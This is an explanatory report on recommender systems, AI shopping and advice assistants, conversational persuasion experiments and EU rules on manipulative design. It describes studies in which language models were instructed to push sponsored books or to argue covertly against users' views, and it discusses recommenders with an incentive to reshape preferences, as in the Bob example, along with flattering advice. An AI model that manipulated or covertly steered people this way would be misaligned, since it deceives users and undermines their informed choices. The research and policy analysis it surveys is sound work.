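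People may have given higher ratings because they enjoyed the programme more, or because they weren't sure how many stars to give it and took the displayed number as a hint. Either effect may be brief, since the researchers asked for ratings straight after the programme.

It can still mislead the recommender. Suppose a viewer would have given a film three stars, but sees a predicted rating of 4.5 and gives it 3.5. The program's error looks like one star when it was really 1.5, and it then trains on the inflated rating. (In later work, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, tested different ways of displaying ratings that might weaken the effect.)

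A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video apps followed people for much longer. In spring 2022, the platform ran a week-long campaign of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 users from a randomly chosen treatment group with 100,000 others. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app gave the reminders a small ranking bonus for each user in the treatment group until that user had received one. About 18 per cent of this group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

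The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the treatment group during the campaign, and still 3.6 per cent higher eight weeks later. Total use rose by about 2 per cent and stayed nearly 1 per cent higher for six weeks.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to an error in the recommender's estimates rather than a change in taste. In their explanation, it had underestimated how much some people already liked celebrity videos. The campaign made it show them one, their responses corrected the estimate, and it kept recommending related videos after the bonus ended. For weeks, it recommended more videos about games, anime and celebrities, and fewer about books and cars.

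Other explanations are hard to exclude. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games videos was about 4 per cent higher than in the comparison group, but the share of celebrity videos was only 0.6 per cent higher. That is odd if the recommender had mainly learned about celebrities. People may instead have got into the habit of staying up late, and they may watch different things at night. They also played a larger proportion of the recommended videos in almost every category, which could reflect better recommendations or a greater appetite for videos in general.

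The effect is also startlingly large. It implies that late-night use nearly doubled among the people the campaign caused to see a reminder, even though the bonus could give each of them only one extra clip.

This is good evidence that a brief change to a recommender can affect behaviour for two months, but not that it changed what people wanted. To test whether people's wants had changed, the platform could have shown both groups the same random selection of videos after the campaign. If their choices still differed, the recommender's updated estimates could not explain the difference.

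Surveys also can't easily answer this question. Reusch, Bomnüter and Ellersdorfer (2026) surveyed 129 people about Spotify and found that those who valued its recommender more also reported that their musical taste had expanded more. The recommender may have broadened their taste, or people who enjoy exploring music may find it more useful.

### Tastes that never get a chance to develop

A recommender might also do harm by changing people's tastes too little. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* (2026), the marketing researcher Samsun Knight describes a mathematical model in which people need some exposure to a style before they appreciate it, but tire of it after too much. For example, a listener might give a new style of music 2 out of 10 on first hearing, 8 by the tenth song and 4 by the fiftieth. A platform that tests the style for three songs will drop it. If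 the platform instead measures enjoyment around the tenth song, it may keep playing the style until the listener is sick of it.

In Knight's model, a platform can make these mistakes for two reasons. It may understand how familiarity affects taste but judge the results over weeks, even though tastes develop over years. Or it may treat engagement as a measure of quality and overlook how its own recommendations made a style familiar or stale. The platform's predictions can then be very accurate and still leave people worse off. It correctly predicts that listeners won't enjoy the unfamiliar style, and never plays the style for long enough to get evidence against that prediction.

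Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that Knight also ran a thousand simulated trials. The flawed recommender eventually stopped exploring altogether. Moderate random errors made users better off in the long run because they gave users a break from their favourites and introduced them to new styles. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, points out that too much error made things worse, and that a platform could add variety on purpose instead of relying on mistakes.

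Knight's main example is hip-hop, which many listeners took years to appreciate. If an algorithm had controlled all music discovery in 1978, he argues, it would have tested hip-hop on fans of disco and funk, seen low engagement and dropped it. But radio stations avoided hip-hop for years, and it spread anyway. The argument therefore holds only if a platform has far more control over what people hear than radio had.

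The model has no data from real listeners. In the Netflix experiment, a better recommender slightly increased the variety of what people watched, which suggests that accuracy need not narrow people's choices. But the experiment lasted 60 days, and Knight argues that tests of this length cannot detect slow changes in taste. Salvador also reports that a new Spotify system for podcasts increased the discovery of new shows by up to 14.3 per cent in the company's own tests, so streaming companies have some interest in variety.

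Knight's concern is almost the reverse of Russell's. In the talk show example, the viewer was better off with a program that considered only the next click. But if the unfamiliar item had been a kind of music the viewer would come to love, that program would never have recommended it.

### Learning or distortion?

Tastes change through experience. People learn to like coffee and opera, and a friend who lends them records may change their taste for life. Economists have long treated some tastes as acquired through exposure. A recommender that never changed anyone's taste would be a poor guide to music, so changing people's preferences is not harmful in itself.

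This reply doesn't fully answer Russell, who worries about which changes a program would cause. A recommender, unlike a friend, might choose records based on which taste will produce the most listening over the next year. Recommenders differ less from radio stations and advertisers, which have always had commercial reasons to encourage certain tastes.

It is also unclear which preferences a system should serve once they have changed. At the curious viewer's click rates, 30 recommendations of the documentary would get 15 clicks and 30 of the talk show would get 9. At the hooked viewer's rates, the documentary would get 6 and the talk show 24. The curious viewer would therefore choose the documentary for both versions of themselves, while the hooked viewer would choose the talk show for both.

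*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with Bob, a man whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the idea at first, so the first conspiracy video scores −100. Once he has changed his mind, each further video scores +100. A recommender that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it predicts more than two interactions.

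Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him if the company measured them before he became a conspiracy theorist, but would keep him one if it measured them afterwards. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences count and find flaws in all of them. Some reward influence that seems clearly wrong, while others are so cautious that the system would have to do nothing in many situations.

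We can't tell from the numbers alone which changes are acceptable. The same numbers could describe a program that gives Bob conspiracy videos or one that leads somebody who hated opera to love it, and many people would approve of the second. Krueger and colleagues suggest that one relevant difference is whether a change results from good arguments or evidence, since nobody should want to prevent changes that do. A record of clicks doesn't contain that information.

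Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a related difficulty with updating user profiles. If a user becomes interested in politics independently, a system that keeps using the old profile will recommend too few political articles. But updating the profile requires determining whether the system's own recommendations created the interest.

A company could ask people whether they are glad that their tastes have changed, or let them limit what they see. A viewer who is hooked on the talk show but asks for less of it doesn't welcome the new taste, but one who asks for more may have learned to enjoy something, or may be like Bob, who would tell the company he was glad to have found the conspiracy videos.

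## What changes when people ask an AI assistant instead of choosing from a list?

A recommender has to infer what people want, mostly from their clicks. An AI assistant, which uses a language model to answer questions and give advice in ordinary language, can ask them. It can also give reasons for a suggestion, respond to doubts and sometimes place the order. An assistant could use these abilities to help a customer find a better kettle or to persuade them to buy a worse one.

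### From a page of kettles to one

Suppose a customer wants to buy a kettle. They can search a shop's website, ask a voice assistant for a suggestion, or have an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks itself) buy one for them.

| Step | Ranked list | Single spoken recommendation | Agent that chooses and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the need | Customer types "kettle" and may set filters | Customer explains what matters and may answer questions | Customer gives an instruction, such as "a quiet kettle under £40" |
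| Seeing the options | Customer sees a page of kettles and can scroll on | Customer hears about one kettle, and about others only by asking | Customer may see no alternatives |
| Comparing | Customer compares prices, pictures and ratings | Customer hears the assistant's description and reasons | Software compares |
| Choosing | Customer picks | Customer accepts, refuses or asks for another | Software picks |
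| Paying | Customer pays | Customer pays | Software pays, usually after the customer approves |

When a customer looks for a kettle in a ranked list, the order affects which ones they notice, but the others are still on the page. A spoken recommendation works more like a default, because the customer only has to say yes. A customer who approves an AI agent's purchase can judge whether the kettle is acceptable, but would have to repeat the search to find out whether a better one was available. Many services fall between these cases, such as those that show a shortlist with a sentence about each product.

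Seeing less is not always a disadvantage. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) mathematically models shoppers who give too much weight to whichever of price or quality stands out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a premium kettle is worth £100 to a customer and costs £50, while a basic one is worth £30 and costs £20. The difference in quality stands out, so the customer buys the premium kettle and gains £50.

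An assistant then finds a mid-range kettle elsewhere, worth £80 to the customer and costing £35. Competition brings the premium kettle down to £48. The assistant correctly shortlists the premium kettle, which would leave the customer £52 better off, and the mid-range one, which would leave them £45 better off. But their quality is similar, so the difference in price now stands out. If the customer gives quality half its proper weight, the premium kettle seems to be worth £2 more than its price and the mid-range one £5 more. The customer buys the mid-range kettle and is £5 worse off than before, although the best option was on the shortlist and had become cheaper.

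An AI agent would have bought the premium kettle. The model assumes that the agent has accurate information about the customer's preferences and ranks products only by them. Even then, sellers adjust their prices in response, and Guo and colleagues find that customers as a group can be worse off with the agent a platform prefers than with no AI.

### Shops and advertisements inside assistants

In surveys cited in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), about a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults said they used AI every day. Up to 20 per cent of people who use language models regularly ask them for personal advice, according to *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that 30 to 45 per cent of American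 consumers research or compare products with generative AI. About 23 per cent made a purchase with help from AI in December 2025. That help may have been a single question, so the figure does not show how many people let an agent choose.

Companies have started to offer such agents. Guo and colleagues (November 2026) describe an Amazon assistant that can fill a shopping cart and make routine purchases, and a Meta assistant that buys products with the customer's approval. Amazon also lists over 100 million products from other merchants, and its software can complete the purchase for tens of millions of them. OpenAI announced a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

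AI answers now carry advertisements too. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google put advertisements in its AI Overviews, the written answers above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by December. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly earning money at a rate of about 100 million dollars a year.

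### When the answer is the advertisement

An advertisement can appear beside an answer, or the assistant can promote a product in the answer itself. To test the effect of promotion within the conversation, Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue, and randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page and others talked to one of five language models.

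| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The persuasive chat, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
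| The persuasive chat, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each participant who noticed a bias was scored on the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted. Those who noticed no bias scored zero, and the detection score is the average across all participants. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time.

Moving from the search page to a neutral chat made a difference of only 4.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Instructing the assistant to persuade added another 34 points. The experiment didn't include a search page with equally persuasive sales copy, so it doesn't show how much of this effect depends on conversation. Labels and a warning reduced the effect by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Hiding the intent to persuade halved the effect, measured from the 20 per cent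 baseline, so persuasion that was harder to notice was also weaker.

Participants may have been easy to steer because they didn't care much which book they got. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead of the book, roughly two thirds took the dollar in every version. People might resist more when choosing a mattress or a mortgage. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasive versions.

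Customers who suspect a bias can defend themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* found that a short prompt asking for a table countered sponsored recommendations in twelve language models. A table restores some of the comparison that a single recommendation omits. But the tests covered only what the models recommended, and a customer who doesn't notice a bias has little reason to ask for a table.

Ordinary uses of generative AI in shops have had much smaller effects. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven randomised experiments at a large international online retailer in 2023 and 2024. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3 per cent, but the comparison group had no live help. Better handling of search queries and AI-written product descriptions raised sales by 2 to 3 per cent, and AI-written advertising had no detectable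 effect.

More people bought something, but they didn't spend more per order. They also didn't return more products or give lower ratings, which suggests the AI mostly helped them find things they wanted. But Fang and colleagues could not tell whether more people bought because of better information or better salesmanship. One of the researchers worked for the retailer and two consulted for it.

### What sways a shopping agent

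If software chooses the product, sellers have to influence the software. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) estimated how a product's position, labels and price affect an AI agent's choice. The usual formula converts these estimates into the multipliers below. A multiplier of 2 means a feature doubles the odds that the agent picks a product over an otherwise identical one.

| Feature | August 2025 | September 2025 | September, told to ignore position | September, told to ignore position and put price first |
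|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row of the page | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| "Overall Pick" label | 6.7 | 8.9 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| "Sponsored" label | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Price 10 per cent higher | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The agent avoided products labelled "Sponsored", whereas the labels in the book experiment had little effect on people. But it strongly favoured products that the shop had marked as its overall pick, so a shop can still use such a label to steer customers who never see the page. A product's position on the page also affected the agent's choices, even though software can easily read the whole page. The effect of the top row grew noticeably within a month, so sellers and customers can't assume that an agent will keep behaving the same way.

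Customers have more influence over an agent than these defaults suggest. When the instructions put price first, the "Overall Pick" label lost most of its effect and the agent became far more sensitive to price. An agent that follows a clear instruction could resist a shop's choice architecture better than a tired person. If many customers give no such instruction, their agents' shared quirks could concentrate purchases on the same products, just as identical AI agents crowded onto one road.

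### Do people follow an assistant's advice?

In the largest trial of personal advice, the UK government's AI Security Institute had 2,302 people talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, which was then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had asked about personal matters said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the hobby group.

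The difference of 16 percentage points is more informative than the headline figure of 75 per cent, because the hobby group's answers show how readily people report following any suggestion. Neither figure measures how much the chatbot changed what people did, because the researchers relied on people's own reports without checking their behaviour, and someone it advised to walk more may already have planned to.

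People did not seem much more careful when more was at stake. Over 60 per cent reported following advice that the researchers' software rated as high-stakes. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent.

The advice had no lasting effect on well-being compared with the chat about hobbies. People who followed advice felt better afterwards, but this was equally true in the hobby group. Those who followed advice may already have been more motivated to change something in their lives. Luettgau and colleagues filtered out potentially harmful replies, which would otherwise have reached about 1 per cent of participants, so the trial does not show that unfiltered advice is safe.

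Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. People became slightly more willing to take its advice each day, whether or not it had personal information about them. At first, those with a personalised chatbot were less willing than the others. Some of those chatbots had instructions to personalise but no information about the user yet, so the instructions may have put people off.

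After five days, many participants also felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Participants whose chatbot had details from a questionnaire did not report this decline for friends and experts. Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so we can't tell whether answering the same questions twice without one would have had a similar effect.

People's readiness to follow advice matters more when the advice is poor. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) found chatbots less helpful than search engines to people making medical decisions. The consumer organisation Which? put 40 everyday questions about money, law, health and travel to six AI tools and found inaccurate, unclear and risky answers. But people don't follow all the advice they get. A quarter of those who received personal advice in the British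 trial said they had not acted on it, and Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

### How persuasive is a conversation?

Political persuasion is a harder test than advice, which people usually request, because the program argues for a position that the user may reject. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most persuasive model moved them by almost 12 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

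| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A model trained with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| One version of GPT-4o instead of another, with different later training | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for leading commercial ones |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | 2.3 |
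| Personalisation | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the user's mind, then used it to select replies, much as a recommendation system selects films. Personalisation had only a small effect, which counts against the idea that hypernudges get great power from matching messages to individuals. But the models had only a short profile of each person, while a commercial assistant may have months of conversations.

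The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. About 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month.

In a 2025 *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues tested whether talking with a chatbot affects people's support for candidates. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that over 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale. A chatbot that agreed with people had little effect on them. According to Scientific American, the shifts were larger in Canada and Poland, and many participants still felt persuaded a month later.

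A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with online workers, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The online workers moved people by 4.7 points, the fundraisers by 6.9, the debaters by 8.3 and AI by nearly 13. When the researchers made AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage seems to come from how much it can write, since it made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down.

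Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

AI can also persuade people to act. In the same research, it increased the amount people donated from a £1 bonus by an average of 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that conversations with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The conversations mainly increased signing among people who already supported the cause, much as vaccination reminders mainly affected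 people who already had some intention to act.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

The researchers in these experiments paid people to have the conversation, but in ordinary life a user may never raise the subject. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant and paid 3,160 Americans to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the assistant to argue against some users' opinions on universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever it could naturally.

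Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question about supporting a payment of $1,500 a month, the eight weeks produced a shift of 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, while the single conversation produced a shift of 21 points.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of users never saw a mention, although the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open attempt. People who saw more mentions were not more persuaded.

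The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, before it could fade. If 40 per cent of the effect lasted a month, as in the *Science* experiment, it would still be about 0.14 standard deviations, four times the effect of the covert persuasion.

Covert persuasion also led users to rate the assistant as slightly more biased and made them less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company could have its assistant argue more forcefully, but users would then be more likely to notice the persuasion.

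Few people ask assistants about elections. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of American conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the congressional elections. About 0.5 per cent of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. This lack of demand is hardly an obstacle in shopping, where customers start the conversation and want a recommendation. The results on basic income are therefore weak evidence that sponsored answers would have little effect.

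The same persuasive ability can correct mistakes. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. In everyday use, this effect depends partly on whether the assistant challenges its users or agrees with them.

### Handing over judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for cases where the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, or where users left moral judgements or personal decisions to it. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product.

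To protect privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. One model removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. A stronger model rated each type of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, asking the assistant what to do about one important decision might be rated moderate, and leaving many decisions in different parts of life to it might be rated severe.

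Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which the assistant confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Severe cases of handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer, though each type occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe cases of any type occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software.

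These are rates of potential harm. Asking for help with a difficult message is often sensible, and a single conversation seldom shows what the user did next. The researchers found signs that users had acted on a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some users sent messages the assistant had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others probably had regrets but didn't tell the assistant.

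The ratings are uncertain. Over 95 per cent fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so rating every conversation "mild" would meet that standard for all but the severe cases. Small errors also matter when cases are so rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, such mistakes would account for about two thirds of a rate of 0.076 per cent.

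In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the assistant, its users or the kind of people who give ratings had changed. Users gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Stanford University (2026) reports a similar pattern in research on flattering advice. People preferred this advice even though it left them surer that they were right and less empathetic.

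Companies use ratings from users to train AI assistants, much as a recommender learns from clicks. A thumbs-up given straight after a conversation can't show whether the user was still glad of the advice a month later.

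## When does steering become manipulation, and what does the law forbid?

Most of the steering described so far is legal, and people often welcome it. To call it manipulation is to make a further claim, that the influence wrongs the person it works on. Philosophers disagree about what would justify that claim, and their answers are easiest to compare on particular cases:

- A navigation app preselects the route that uses the least fuel. A label says that this route saves fuel and takes two minutes longer than the fastest one.
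- An online shop shows a row of products headed "Customers also bought" below a kettle.
- A video app ranks clips by how long they are likely to keep each viewer watching. One viewer means to stop at midnight but often carries on until two.

### Reflection, secrecy and weakness

Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, uses nearly the same test.

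The eco-friendly route does fairly well on this test. The default works partly through inertia, but the label tells drivers what they need to decide whether the fuel saved is worth two extra minutes. Without the label, most would have no reason to think about it. The shop's list also passes if its heading is true, because customers can weigh what other people bought. If the shop fills the row with its own brand, the heading gives customers a false reason to buy. The feed does worst, because the next clip starts before the viewer has decided whether to watch it.

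The word "sufficiently" is hard to apply. Graphic warnings about smoking appeal to fear more than to reflection, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that these warnings do not clearly count as manipulation. The same is true of an attractive film poster, which also prompts little reflection.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more narrowly, as influencing people's decisions intentionally and covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities", as quoted by Carroll and colleagues. Under this definition, the labelled route and the honest list are not manipulation because they are not covert. A false claim that only two kettles are left is manipulation, because it exploits customers' fear of missing out and works only if they don't know it is false.

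The feed is harder to classify. Most viewers know that the app is designed to keep them watching, but not that it picked a particular clip because that clip kept similar people up late. People may not know how a system makes its decisions, how engineers trained it, or that it exists at all, and Carroll and colleagues find it unclear which kind of ignorance should matter.

Secrecy does not seem essential to manipulation. If it were, the company could stop manipulating the viewer just by adding a notice that the feed is built to hold attention, but somebody can read the notice and still find it hard to stop. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels did little to make a chatbot less persuasive.

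Some philosophers therefore drop the requirement of secrecy. They count an influence as manipulation if it undermines people's ability to choose in line with their own goals, for example by exploiting a passing mood, even if it does so openly. The feed then counts as manipulation because the viewer's goal was to stop at midnight. This account handles the feed best, but it requires some way to tell what the viewer's goals are, since someone still watching at two may have changed their mind about going to bed.

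### Is the wrong done to individuals or to everybody?

Philosophers who take this view also argue that the usual complaints about online manipulation focus too much on individuals. They think that manipulation is worse the more likely it is to succeed and the more it worsens the person's choice, and that most targeted advertising scores low on both. *Measuring Automated Influence* (Susser and Grimaldi, 2021) describes an experiment in which advertisements matched to people's psychological traits were nearly 50 per cent more effective than generic ones, but fewer than 1 per cent of the people who saw them bought anything. Advertisers also exploited biases long before they had personal data.

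The stronger complaint, on this view, concerns groups. If a million people read a message, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of acting differently because of it, the message will almost certainly change the behaviour of between 900 and 1,100 of them. The philosophers call this stochastic manipulation. They are troubled most that a few people hold such power over a population that never agreed to it.

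This argument explains why influence can matter even when hardly anybody notices it, but it also stretches the meaning of "manipulation". If an honest label persuades a thousand drivers to take the eco-friendly route, nobody's judgement has failed, though people who live along that route may reasonably want a say. They would be objecting to unaccountable power, as with the recommendation power that Franck and Peitz describe, and being more honest with drivers would not resolve that objection.

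The argument also relies on averages, which can hide a badly affected minority. Its defenders accept that some individuals suffer serious manipulation, such as people whom recommendations lead into conspiracy theories. *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* discusses Molly Russell, a British teenager who died after Instagram and Pinterest recommended material about depression and self-harm to her. The coroner found that online material had contributed to her death. Lost time is a more ordinary harm, and a viewer who regularly loses two hours of sleep to a feed has a complaint even if the feed has little effect on most people.

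### Can software manipulate without intending to?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentional, but a ranking program has no intentions in the ordinary sense. Carroll and colleagues approach the problem by separating four elements used in definitions of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

In their terms, a system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if its behaviour is best understood as the result of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. They stress that calling this intent does not imply that the system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for the system.

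An incentive alone is not manipulation, and harmful behaviour can be accidental. For example, the video app might show somebody a gloomy clip at 1 a.m. as part of its random exploration, and the viewer might stay for another hour. If the app then learns to show gloomy clips to everybody who is up late, the behaviour is systematic.

One possible test, based on work by Kenton and colleagues, is to change the consequences of the program's choices and see whether it adapts. Engineers could retrain the program on simulated viewers who leave when shown gloomy clips but stay for cliffhangers. If it switches to cliffhangers, its behaviour depends on what keeps people watching, not on the content of the clips. Carroll and colleagues think such methods could help measure intent, but researchers have not agreed on a method.

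A program can learn a manipulative strategy even if no designer wanted it to. For example, a recommender that maximises engagement might steer people into long video series because they keep watching once they feel that stopping would waste the hours they have already spent. Their viewing data would look the same as if they were enthusiastic.

Harm is no easier to define than intent, because some systems are meant to change people. A program that chooses maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't change their beliefs. Carroll and colleagues conclude that without an agreed definition or reliable measurements, nobody can rule out that systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. This is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that any particular feed manipulates people.

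In the three cases, the company's intentions may matter more than the program's, because people choose the objective. According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate others without being aware that they intend to, if they pursue an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. By that standard, a company that ranks clips by viewing time and ignores evidence that some viewers struggle to stop could be manipulating them, even if its software cannot.

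### Some option has to come first

Defenders of nudges, including Sunstein, often argue that some choice architecture is unavoidable. An app steers drivers whether it preselects the fastest route or the greenest one. Susser and Grimaldi accept that influence is neither good nor bad in itself, since everybody is subject to it all the time. They write that what matters is how a technology influences people and whose interests it serves.

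The reply that some arrangement is unavoidable works against anyone who objects to influence as such, but it does not make all arrangements equally acceptable. A shop that must list its kettles in some order can rank them by price, customer ratings or its own commission. The need for an order does not justify ranking them by commission and labelling the result "recommended for you".

Many features are also avoidable. A feed needs an order, but it could end after 50 clips, and the app could wait for a tap before playing the next one. No shop needs a false stock warning. Even personalisation is optional. Alibaba gave some customers a homepage without it, although the company lost sales.

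One way to compare arrangements is to ask whether people would accept them if the company explained its reasons. Many drivers would probably accept a greener default route that adds two minutes to their trip. A viewer who wants to stop at midnight would be unlikely to agree to a feed that makes stopping harder. But acceptance is weaker evidence once a system has changed what people want, as with Bob and the conspiracy videos.

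### What EU law forbids today

Several overlapping EU laws cover these practices, each with its own threshold. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

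A second ban in the same article covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Like the first, it applies only when the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Under both bans, the distortion can be the system's objective or just its effect. A regulator therefore doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to distort behaviour, though lawyers may argue about what the word "purposefully" adds.

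The AI Act's harm threshold excludes most everyday steering. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* criticised an earlier draft for covering only subliminal techniques, which have little evidence of an effect, and proposed counting harm to people's time and autonomy. Legislators then added manipulative and deceptive techniques, but the Act's preamble describes significant harm mainly as harm to health and financial interests, so a few late nights would probably not qualify.

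The Digital Services Act (DSA) has a lower threshold for online platforms, which publish material from their users or from independent sellers, because it requires no proof of harm. Article 25 forbids platforms to design or run interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. However, it excludes practices already covered by the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices or personal data, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. The rules on commercial practices cover much of what shops do to customers, including misleading them.

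*You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) explains two other articles of the DSA that deal with recommenders. Under Article 27, platforms must disclose the main criteria behind their recommendations and any ways for users to influence them. A platform that offers several ways to order items must give users direct access to that choice. Article 38 applies only to very large platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender, they must offer at least one option that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things like a person's interests.

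Article 38 does not make the option without profiling the default, and most people tend to stay with defaults. It also allows that option to be designed for engagement. A feed that showed everyone the clips that hold the average viewer longest would use no profile, but could still keep someone watching late into the night.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, and its rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

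According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 10 of the proposed act would ban manipulative interfaces much as the DSA does, but for every business that deals with consumers online. It would therefore cover streaming services and shops that sell only their own goods. The act would also list designs that are always illegal, and the Commission could extend that list. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) gives the example of falsely claiming that a product is almost sold out. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

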